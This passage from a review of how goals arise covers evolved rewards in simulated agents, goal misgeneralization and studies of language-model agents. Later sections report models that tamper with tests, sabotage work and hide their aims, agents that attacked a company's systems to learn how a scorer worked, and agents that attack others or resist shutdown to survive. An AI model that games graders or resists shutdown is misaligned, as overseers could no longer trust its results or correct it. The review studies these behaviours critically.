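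Newborns inherit no behaviour. Each starts with a random neural network and trains it by proximal policy optimization, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with an update every 1,024 steps. The average life in the basic world lasts 6,310 steps, so the average agent gets about six updates before it dies. Because agents are born without instincts, the shielding that Ackley and Littman described, in which good instincts protect a bad reward, cannot occur.

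### A liking for effort

Kanagawa and Doya ran the basic world five times with different random seeds. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, and they examined the last 5,000 agents of each. The weight for food was almost always positive and mostly above 4. The weight for effort was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two.

The size of a weight is weak evidence of selection, because Cauchy changes accumulate quickly. Ignoring the limits, a weight that had no effect on survival would typically drift about 7 units from its starting value in 350 generations. The direction of change is better evidence, because a drifting weight would be as likely to end up negative as positive, and the food weight went up in all five runs. The slightly negative effort weights probably reflect selection too, since a drifting weight would not often stay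 that close to zero. The strongly positive effort weights are harder to interpret, because selection may have favoured them or they may have drifted upwards without doing enough harm to be removed.

Effort uses a lot of energy in this world. In preliminary runs of about a million steps, Kanagawa and Doya tried several levels of energy use, with ten runs for each. No population died out at the level they eventually chose. When pushing used 50% more energy, five of the ten populations died out, and when it used twice as much, all of them did.

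Kanagawa and Doya had expected a mild dislike of effort, which saves energy, and were surprised that a strong liking could persist. They guess that it helps the young. A newborn that has never eaten gets no information from its food reward, while a reward for pushing immediately teaches it to move about, which brings it into contact with food. This resembles the reward for opening boxes that Singh and colleagues found in their search for optimal rewards. Kanagawa and Doya add that the same liking could hinder an adult that already knows how to forage, and suggest letting rewards change as an agent grows up. They did not include agents whose liking for effort faded with age, which would have been a good test of the explanation.

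If an agent's reward weight for effort is high, effort can easily earn it more reward than food does. Suppose the weights for effort and food are both 5 and the agent eats one item every 1,000 steps, the average rate in the basic world. It gets 5 units of reward for the food. If we count full power as 1, then 1,000 steps at full power bring 5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 50 units, and far more on the scale printed in the preprint. Such an agent learns mostly to move at full power, and it survives only if doing so happens to bring in enough food.

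### When food is plentiful, hidden or harmful

That may be possible in the basic world because new food is equally likely to appear anywhere. Kanagawa and Doya suspected that this lets agents survive by moving randomly, and tried other arrangements of food.

| World | Average life (steps) | Weight for food | Weight for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6,310 | Strongly positive | Slightly negative or strongly positive |
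| Larger, with sparser food | 5,718 | Strongly positive | As in the basic world, but a little lower |
| Smaller, with denser food | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food concentrated in the centre | 74,318 | Little change | Little change |
| Food concentrated in a corner, and moving to the next | 6,794 | Strongly positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

In the last of these worlds, the food moves elsewhere after the agents have eaten 1,000 items. Agents there live about as long and eat about as much as in the basic world, which suggests that life is about as hard, yet the strong liking for effort disappeared. Kanagawa and Doya argue that agents have to learn more when food is clustered and moves, which favours rewards that save energy. The result fits the idea that a liking for effort survives only where moving about is nearly as good as looking for food.

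They also conclude that too much food can stop evolution, because selection becomes weak when everyone eats well. But weak selection alone would let the weights drift, and the weights were by far the most stable in the smaller world. A simpler explanation is that the smaller world had far fewer births, and therefore fewer mutations. With lives 19 times as long and a limit of 200 agents, it had room for roughly 17,000 lives in ten million steps, compared with more than 200,000 in the basic world. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of generations would distinguish between the two explanations.

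In two other worlds, some of the food was poor or poisonous. Agents could tell it from normal food at a distance and had a separate reward weight for it. Poor food supplied 0.2 units of energy, and its weight ended up anywhere from clearly negative to positive, while the weight for normal food was always strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that disliking poor food can be useful because it keeps agents focused on normal food.

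More strangely, agents in most runs evolved to like poison. The preprint gives the energy loss per poisonous item as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another. This world held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones. An agent that met them in those proportions and ate everything would gain 3 units from every three normal items and lose at most 0.6 on the fourth, a net gain of at least 0.6 per item. Liking poison would therefore reduce such an agent's energy gain without starving it. Selection still favours agents without this liking, but perhaps too weakly to remove it within a few hundred generations. Kanagawa and Doya compare the variety in these minor rewards to individual tastes.

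### Predators and pitfalls

A mistake about predators should do more harm. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added a second species that hunts the first. Prey and predators each inherit four reward weights, for eating, for effort, for seeing prey nearby, and for seeing predators nearby. Prey can't learn to avoid predators from being eaten, but a negative weight for seeing predators works like an inborn fear, because a prey agent that has it loses reward as a predator approaches and learns to avoid the experience.

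Prey evolved a liking for effort in all five runs of the standard world, while predators evolved a liking in some runs and a dislike in others. The prey result makes drift seem a less likely explanation for the liking, although the energy demands and dangers differ from those in the first study.

Prey often evolved fear of predators, but not always. In two of the five runs, most prey had a positive weight for predators and strongly liked one another's company. In another run, the prey split into two branches after about five million steps. One branch liked company, lived in larger groups and mostly had positive weights for predators. The other was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came near. The two branches lived side by side for millions of steps before the fearful one overtook the sociable one. Kanagawa and Doya interpret the branches as two different defences.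 When they gave predators wider mouths, which made hunting easier, prey evolved both more fear and more liking for company.

Surprisingly, those predators also evolved a reward weight for eating that was negative on average. In one run, predators with a strong liking for food ate so many prey that the prey population collapsed, and the predators died out after two million steps. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating may keep hunting sustainable. They left the extinct population out of the comparison and replaced it with a sixth run. That is reasonable for studying what evolves in surviving populations, but it means the averages come only from predators that did not destroy their own food supply.

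A further experiment tested whether any danger would produce fear by replacing the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an agent on contact. Five of the seven populations survived, and in all five the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls, probably because food piled up around them. An agent that approached a pitfall found more to eat, and it could often survive falling in. Some agents fell in three or four times. An observer who knew only the evolved reward would conclude that pitfalls were good for these agents, when the pitfalls were really a cue to where the food was.

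### Selection without a reward

In all these worlds, evolution shapes a reward and the reward shapes behaviour. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a September preprint by an independent researcher, removes the reward. Shkolnikov evolved controllers for a simulated "bacteria bot" that floats in a virtual Petri dish with two dots, one of which is food. At short range, the bot senses the direction and strength of each dot's signal. A weaker long-range signal marks roughly where the food should be, and a built-in guidance command pushes the bot gently towards it. The controller adds its own push. In the worlds where the controller uses the bot's sensors, it is a linear rule with 20 adjustable numbers.

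Each controller has a clock that runs down, and the clock runs 20 times more slowly near food. When it reaches zero, a mutated copy of a controller picked at random from those still running takes over the same body, with its position and speed unchanged. If a controller spends a share p of its time near food, it lasts

1 / (1 − 0.95p)

times as long as one that never gets there. At p = 0.034 it lasts only 3% longer, while at p = 0.856 it lasts more than five times as long, and so has many more chances to be copied. Controllers never sense their clocks, and they receive no reward or score. They do not learn during their lives either.

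In the first version of the world, the guidance command was accurate enough to bring the bot close to the food. Controllers evolved an almost constant backward push rather than the sensor-based steering Shkolnikov had expected. The bot turns to face its direction of travel only above a certain speed, and the push kept it below that speed. Its heading therefore stayed fixed, and the push always pointed the same way across the dish. Together, the push and the guidance command held the bot just inside the zone around the food. A controller with no sensors did equally well by pushing backward with constant force. Shkolnikov's hand-written steering did better than both, so selection had found a solution that was easy to reach and missed a better one.

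He then let the food move without updating the long-range signal, which made a constant push much less useful. The initial controllers spent 3.4% of their time near food. In three runs, evolved populations reached 68.4%, 74.0% and 85.6%. The best constant push he could find reached 40.5%, and his handwritten steering reached 67.4%. Populations in which food had no effect on the clock stayed below 40.5%, and evolved controllers did much worse when he removed the signal for the direction of food. Together, these results are good evidence that the controllers had evolved to steer by that signal. However, the 40.5% limit applies only to constant pushes, so a blind controller that pushed in some rhythm might do better.

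Once this steering had evolved, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food signal, so controllers that had steered towards food now steered away from it. Populations that he stopped from evolving further spent less than 1% of their time near food. Those that kept evolving recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs, and the typical weight on the food signal changed sign. In these populations the size of mutations could itself evolve, and variation grew after the swap. Recovery was much less reliable with mutations of a fixed size. At one setting, populations stayed near zero in every run, and at the other they reached 44.2%, 53.1% and 4.8%.

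In a separate test, the other dot became the food. Populations that kept evolving spent 80.2%, 54.0% and 71.5% of their time near the new food, compared with 43.3%, 17.3% and 19.8% for frozen populations.

The 2,048 lineages in each population shared the same world and founders, so Shkolnikov counts each condition as three observations, too few to estimate how well the method works in general. All the results come from one kind of simulated body and one kind of need.

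Shkolnikov acknowledges a more basic limit, that differential survival still acts as a fitness criterion for the population, even though no controller receives it. The experimenter decided that food would slow the clock and by how much. The lack of reward for controllers is also not unique to this design, since Floreano and Mondada's homing robots received none either. The newer parts are the way controllers replace one another in a body that keeps moving, and how Shkolnikov wants to use the result.

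### The artificial id

Shkolnikov wants to give AI agents a component of this general kind. A language model doing long tasks usually depends on a harness, the software around the model that gives it objectives, checks its work, and decides when it should retry or stop. People write most of these rules in advance, and the rules can fail when circumstances change. He proposes replacing some of them with an "artificial id", a trained component that decides whether the agent should continue, stop, or switch to something else. The language model would be the "ego", working out how to do whatever the id selects. The names come from psychoanalysis, but he uses them only for this division of labour.

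He did not build or test such a system. The experiment supports one premise, that a component far too simple to reason can acquire useful behaviour without being told what to do. It gives no evidence that a drive trained in one setting would transfer to another, which a general-purpose id would require.

He lists nine risks and counts two as demonstrated: the selection of an unintended strategy, as with the backward push, and changes in behaviour while the system is running. He thinks the experiment implies a third, which is that continued adaptation could erode good behaviour when breaking a constraint helps the system persist. The other six are untested, including the risk that an attacker could reshape the drive by tampering with what the agent observes. He argues that permissions should stay outside the id, so that the id can influence what the agent attempts but never extend what the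 agent is allowed to do.

Under this proposal, a designer still has to choose which consequences will strengthen or weaken a pursuit, as Shkolnikov did when he set the clock to slow down near food. If those consequences are a poor match for what users want, the id will adapt to them anyway. Shkolnikov leaves open whether choosing the right ones would be easier than writing the rules of a harness.

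### Is it a drive?

Shkolnikov defines a drive as the influence by which a system's coupling to its environment determines whether its current behaviour continues, stops or changes. The bacteria bots have a drive in this sense, but so would almost any evolving population whose members' success depends on their behaviour.

The controllers have no drive in the narrower sense of an internal state, like hunger, that tracks a need. A controller steers the same way whether its clock is full or nearly empty, because it cannot sense the difference. Individual controllers also don't adapt when the world changes. After left and right were swapped, each controller kept steering away from food until it expired, and the population recovered by replacing it. Shkolnikov accepts this, and attributes agency to the continuing population and its bodies instead of to any one controller. As with Floreano's battery-homing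 robots, though, a population's recovery is little evidence of what any of its members was pursuing.

Kanagawa and Doya's agents come closer, because each has something that ranks outcomes and is separate from its behaviour. If an experimenter set a newborn's food weight to zero and changed nothing else, the agent would no longer learn to seek food for its own sake. The bacteria bot has no equivalent number, because the same 20 values determine both where it goes and how it gets there. An agent that learns during its life would probably also cope with a reversed sensor by itself, since every newborn has to learn what its sensors mean, but Kanagawa and Doya did not test this.

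Even so, their agents have a reward but no hunger drive. The agents can sense their energy, but an item of food brings the same reward to a starving agent as to a full one. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, by contrast, the value of food depends on how much the body needs it. Kanagawa and Doya mention learning based on homeostasis as a possible next step. This could be done by adding an inherited weight that multiplies the food reward by the agent's shortage of energy, and seeing whether selection favors it.

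Letting the bacteria bot sense its clock would probably change little. Food slows the clock by the same factor whether the clock is nearly full or nearly empty, and never refills it, so a controller should stay near food in either case. Saglimbeni and Parisi's robots likewise gained nothing from a hunger signal in worlds where the best action did not depend on their stores. A bot with two clocks, each slowed by a different dot, wouldn't need a drive either if it died when the total ran out. But if it died as soon as either clock reached zero, it would have to go to whichever dot it needed more, and a signal of its own needs could help.

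## Goals that arise from training rather than evolution

In Shkolnikov's Petri dish, behaviour improved because better controllers outlasted worse ones and left more copies. In most present-day AI systems, a training program instead improves a single neural network by adjusting its weights a little at a time. Kanagawa and Doya's newborns also learned by this kind of method, but births and deaths had shaped the reward they learned from. In ordinary training, there is no lineage and people supply the reward.

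### Changing one network in small steps

The usual method relies on a gradient, which shows for every weight in the network how a small change in that weight would affect the result. In reinforcement learning, a simple version of the update is

θ ← θ + α A ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of change in the weights that makes this action more probable. A is the advantage, which is how much better things went after the action than expected, and α sets the size of the step.

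Suppose a robot has a single weight w and turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 it turns right half the time. If it turns right and gets 2 units more reward than expected, the gradient of the log-probability of that turn is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of turning right rises to 52.5%. In an evolving population, a mutation would have to raise w by chance, and its carrier would then have to leave more offspring than its neighbours. Gradient training computes from a single action which way to adjust every weight, even in a network with a billion of them.

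Evolution can work with much less information than training, since it needs only a record of which agents left copies. But both processes keep whatever raised the score under the conditions that happened to hold, and an engineer can't tell from either one what the resulting agent is pursuing.

### Optimisers that produce optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that either training or evolution can produce an agent with its own objective. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. The optimiser was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water.

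Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training searches for weights that score well on a *base objective*, such as total reward.
2. For some tasks, a network that itself searches through plans may score well, so training may arrive at one. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".
3. The network's search needs an objective, which no programmer writes. Training leaves in place some objective that produced good results, the *mesa-objective*.
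4. Different objectives can produce equally good results in training and very different results elsewhere.
5. When conditions change, the network may therefore search competently for the wrong thing.

An agent might get reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective would go to the furniture.

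The second step is the most speculative, and Hubinger and colleagues said that the conditions under which it happens were very poorly understood. They offered human beings as an example that it can happen. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives. Plants succeed with fixed responses, but people plan, and hardly anyone plans to make their genes more common. People who decide not to have children make a choice that selection would penalise, and they make it with a brain that selection produced. In a footnote, they added that they didn't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny and used it mainly to illustrate the idea.

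### Is a single lifetime the better comparison?

Critics of the analogy reply that gradient training is more like learning in one brain than like the evolution of a species. In gradient training, feedback repeatedly adjusts the same weights that determine the next action. Selection affected the connections behind people's decisions only indirectly, by acting on genomes, which influence how a brain starts out and what it finds rewarding. People then formed their aims through experience, and whatever a brain had learned was lost when its owner died. Nearly everyone selection acted on also lacked the concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have made it their aim.

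In Kanagawa and Doya's world, training an AI system would correspond to each agent's own learning rather than the evolution of its reward. The relevant question about people would then be how their aims relate to the rewards their brains produce, since few people try to have as many children as possible anyway.

This is a good objection to the human example, but the red doors example doesn't depend on evolution. A lifetime of learning also leaves people with aims other than reward. A parent, for example, may refuse a drug that would bring more pleasure than looking after a child ever does. Frequent feedback gives us reason to expect a smaller gap between aim and reward in the situations that training covers, but much less reason to expect this in other situations.

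Alexander Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people misunderstand what reward does. In the update rule above, reward affects A, and so changes the weights after the agent has acted. The network need not sense the reward. If an agent gets reward for eating pizza, training strengthens whatever processing led it to the pizza. That processing might involve recognising pizza or following the smell of an oven, but the rule doesn't require it to involve reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

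In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. That excludes Singh and colleagues' worm-hunting agent, which planned with a model and chose actions for the reward it predicted, so reward was its target by construction. According to a forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even with the methods Turner had in mind, an agent could learn to pursue reward, because the update rule would strengthen processing about reward if it led to success in training.

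### A coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of a trained agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, which ends the level. The level also ends if the character hits an obstacle and dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

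Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimization, which Kanagawa and Doya later used. The agents chose their moves from the pixels on the screen, and their networks had no memory. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

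An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often their agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. The agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that. In a similar comparison from a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. It did not seek out coins and kept running to the right past them, so the 59% figure alone does not show that it had partly learned to collect them.

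The goals "go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The agent's estimates of value did not match this behaviour. Proximal policy optimization trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, together with a *critic*, which estimates the value of the present situation. In a test with 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and peaked just before the wall. The actor therefore walked away from the situation that the critic rated highest. The two had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward. Because the critic's function is to help train the actor, it had no influence on the actor's choices after training.

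### Competent, but at the wrong thing

These agents crossed unfamiliar levels but went to the wrong place, and they did so consistently across separate training runs. Incompetent agents would have died, got stuck or wandered about. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent earns little reward in new conditions but still appears to pursue some goal.

To make "looks like" precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ:

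p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d

The first formula gives the probability of the path if the system was pursuing some goal. The second gives its probability if the system was a "device" following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. In both, η is how likely each goal or rule seemed beforehand. Langosco and colleagues tested the method on paths they generated on a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

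| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Mostly random after the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the wrong place is roughly eight million times more probable if an agent produced it than if a device did, a difference of about 16 in natural log probability.

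They did not apply this calculation to CoinRun, and note that it soon becomes impractical in larger worlds. They also state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Like Braitenberg's vehicle, a network that always pressed right, and jumped when something was in the way, would behave much as theirs did without searching through plans. CoinRun therefore supports the last two steps of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, that the wrong goal can look right in training and then fail elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the goal belonged to an inner optimiser.

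The CoinRun agents scored poorly even though their reward was exactly what the researchers intended. Harvey's spinning robots, by contrast, scored well on a badly chosen measure. The coin's fixed position kept training from correcting the CoinRun agents, much as good instincts could shield a bad inherited goal from selection in Ackley and Littman's world.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that such substitutes are often easier to learn than the intended goal, or give feedback more often. In another of their games, an agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory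 at the corner of the screen. Unlike Singh and colleagues' box-opening agents, this one came to pursue an intermediate step without being rewarded for it.

More varied training helped. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, agents became much better at pursuing it. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make agents pursue coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. This remedy also requires engineers to think of the wrong goal first, since the extra variety has to separate it from the right one.

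### How hard language models pursue a given goal

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of mostly human writing. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a person or program can grade. It becomes an agent when it can act by issuing commands, and its goal usually comes from a written instruction.

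Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use their full abilities to reach a goal they have been told to pursue. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose random choices build towers averaging 15 cm, and a model's measuring skill should let it build towers averaging 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures poorly but builds towers as tall as its skill allows would score 1, even though its towers would be shorter.

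In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Measurements of a block had a typical error of 10%, but models could repeat them. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when building something than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

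These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. They note that a low score may reflect a competing goal, such as keeping answers short, which a model could have acquired in training.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found behaviour closer to that seen in CoinRun. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on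 it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

The agent that hoarded keys for chests learned to do so from reward, but Arghal and colleagues did not train their model on these grids. Its attraction to keys probably came from earlier training, perhaps from the many games and stories in which keys matter. The researchers also looked for a representation of the goal inside the network, and recovered a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions from its internal activity. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is stronger evidence that an agent represents an outcome than anything in CoinRun.

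### Learning to satisfy a grader

Automatic grading can also lead a model to learn the wrong goal. Programs that pass a set of tests usually work, but a model can sometimes pass by tampering with the tests. Unlike the CoinRun agent's mistake, tampering during training earns full reward, so the fault lies in the grader. Because training adjusts weights that the model also uses for many other tasks, rewarding tampering may change its behavior on those tasks too.

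In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage work and hide its aims in unrelated tests. When they told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour mostly did not appear. The reward was the same in both cases, so the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour seems to depend on what the cheating meant in context.

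METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

An agent that tries to fool a scorer isn't necessarily a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. For instance, an agent given an impossible task can't choose between completing it without reward and getting the reward without completing it.

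### Three sources of self-preservation

At least three different causes can lead an agent to avoid being switched off, which may make it seem to have a survival drive like an animal's. Each cause leads to different predictions.

| Source | How it arises | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A selected drive | Agents without it left fewer copies | Many generations in which it does not help |
| A means to another goal | The agent predicts that it can't reach its goal when switched off | A goal that it can reach without staying on |
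| Imitation of human text | The model continues a situation as people or characters would | A description that suggests a different kind of character |

The fear of predators that evolved in many of Kanagawa and Doya's prey is a drive in the sense of an internal state, like hunger. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) instead uses "drives" for tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the transcript of a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, without fearing anything. Omohundro similarly argues that such a system would protect its goals from change and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal.

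The argument that an agent will try to stay on requires an agent that can foresee being switched off and chooses actions by their outcomes. Hume's point that means are wanted only for the sake of ends also applies. A robot that wants to win one game has no reason to stay on afterwards, and a robot whose goal is to shut down on time has a reason to cooperate with being switched off. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to state them mathematically.

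Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for self-preservation in language models that had no instruction to survive. Their agents lived on a grid where each move used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and each food item supplied 50. The instructions gave no goal, but they included the rules that an agent without energy would "die" and that agents could "attack and kill" others for their energy.

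In one test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents with 20 units each side by side in a world without food. They repeated the test after adding a sentence to tell each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure through poison |
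|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

When there was a safe route to the treasure, GPT-4o-mini complied half the time and every other model complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models have learned survival-oriented habits of thought from human writing. They also take GPT-4o's drop from 83.3% to 16.7% as a sign that its attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct.

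That second conclusion is hard to accept. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and one with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. We would also expect a general survival drive to affect behavior in both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time to stay alive and always walked into the poison, while GPT-4.1-mini never attacked but usually refused to cross.

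The poison test can't distinguish a goal of surviving from a goal of completing the task either. Agents that complied got about 6.7 steps north on average, compared with about 14 on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had a reason to turn back, as in Omohundro's argument.

A drive produced by selection is the least likely explanation of these results, because no language models have been selected over generations for finding food on a grid. Imitation seems the most likely, particularly in the first test, where the instructions gave the agents no task except managing their energy and used the vocabulary of a survival story.

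In other experiments, the instructions supply more of the motive. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes agents that stop operating when they use up a token budget, so longer reasoning makes them stop sooner. Some were instructed to maximise their own energy and others to maximise the group's. For these agents, staying in operation is at least partly a means to an assigned goal, and the researchers use the word "survival" only as an analogy. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent working for a company that would dismiss it after repeated losses. The agent worked properly under normal conditions but misbehaved under this threat. The researchers connect such misbehaviour to a human-like trait of self-preservation, which they associate with a pattern in the model's internal activity. They suggest this could help to detect and reduce the misbehaviour. This is evidence that something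 inside the model changes along with the behaviour, but the same would be true if the model had learned the trait by imitating people.

### Playing a character

If self-preservation comes from imitation, it may belong to the character that a model is portraying. On this view, a language model has no goals of its own. It has learned to continue text as many different people and fictional characters would, and a prompt about dying agents leads it to write as one of them. One of Masumori and Ikegami's agents apologised to its neighbour before attacking, as a reluctant killer in a novel might. The view also explains how one sentence about a game could change GPT-4o's behaviour. It explains why permission to cheat could stop bad conduct from spreading in Anthropic's experiment, because a character who cheats with permission is not dishonest. Everitt and colleagues mention a related possibility,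 that it is best not to think of language models as agents at all.

An agent's behaviour can be goal-directed even if the agent is only playing a role. Unlike an actor who plays a thief on stage, an agent playing a thief may have working tools and access to real accounts, and so be able to steal. If it finds another route when the first is blocked, and keeps going after setbacks, it shows the plasticity and persistence that Okasha took from Nagel as marks of goal-directedness. These marks concern what a system does, so an agent can have them whether its goal comes from evolution, reward or a role.

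The two descriptions still differ on how stable a goal should be. A goal that belongs to a character should change when the prompt calls for another character, while one that belongs to the model should persist across roles. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across four block-building tasks, and that prompts designed to motivate or discourage them had only a moderate effect. How hard a model works towards a goal may therefore be partly a stable trait of the model, even when the goal comes from the prompt.

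## Agents that evolve to help others or to hide food from them

Selection can favour agents that give up some of their own success to help others. The usual explanation is that the agents they help often carry the same genes, so helping can spread those genes even if the helper leaves fewer copies of itself.

### When helping pays

The biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a rule in 1964. In the form given by Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, selection favours helping if

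r b > c

where b is the fitness the recipient gains, c is the fitness the helper loses, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the helper's genes. It is 1 for a clone, 0.5 for a full sibling and 0 for a random member of the population. Suppose an animal can give up food worth 1 unit to provide another with 4 units. Helping a sibling pays, since 0.5 × 4 = 2 is more than 1. Helping a cousin, with a relatedness of 0.125, does not, since 0.125 × 4 = 0.5.

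Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), working in Lausanne, tested the rule on simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. Two outputs of each robot's neural network drove its wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven. The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning robots. For example, in a group of six identical robots and two others, the chance that a randomly chosen robot's gift reaches one of its clones is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 0.54.

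They combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots still shared about half of their items, as they had at the start, and populations differed widely, as we would expect if the trait was drifting.

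The result was clean partly because the experiment was designed so that the value of a shared item did not depend on how many other robots also shared, whereas in nature it often does. Biologists still debate how general Hamilton's rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) derives a nested set of rules for the different ways one individual's fitness can depend on the behaviour of others.

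Relatedness in Hamilton's sense can exist without family ties. *The inclusive fitness controversy* gives the example of "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which a gene might give its carriers a green beard and make them help anyone else who has one.

### A reward for other agents' apples

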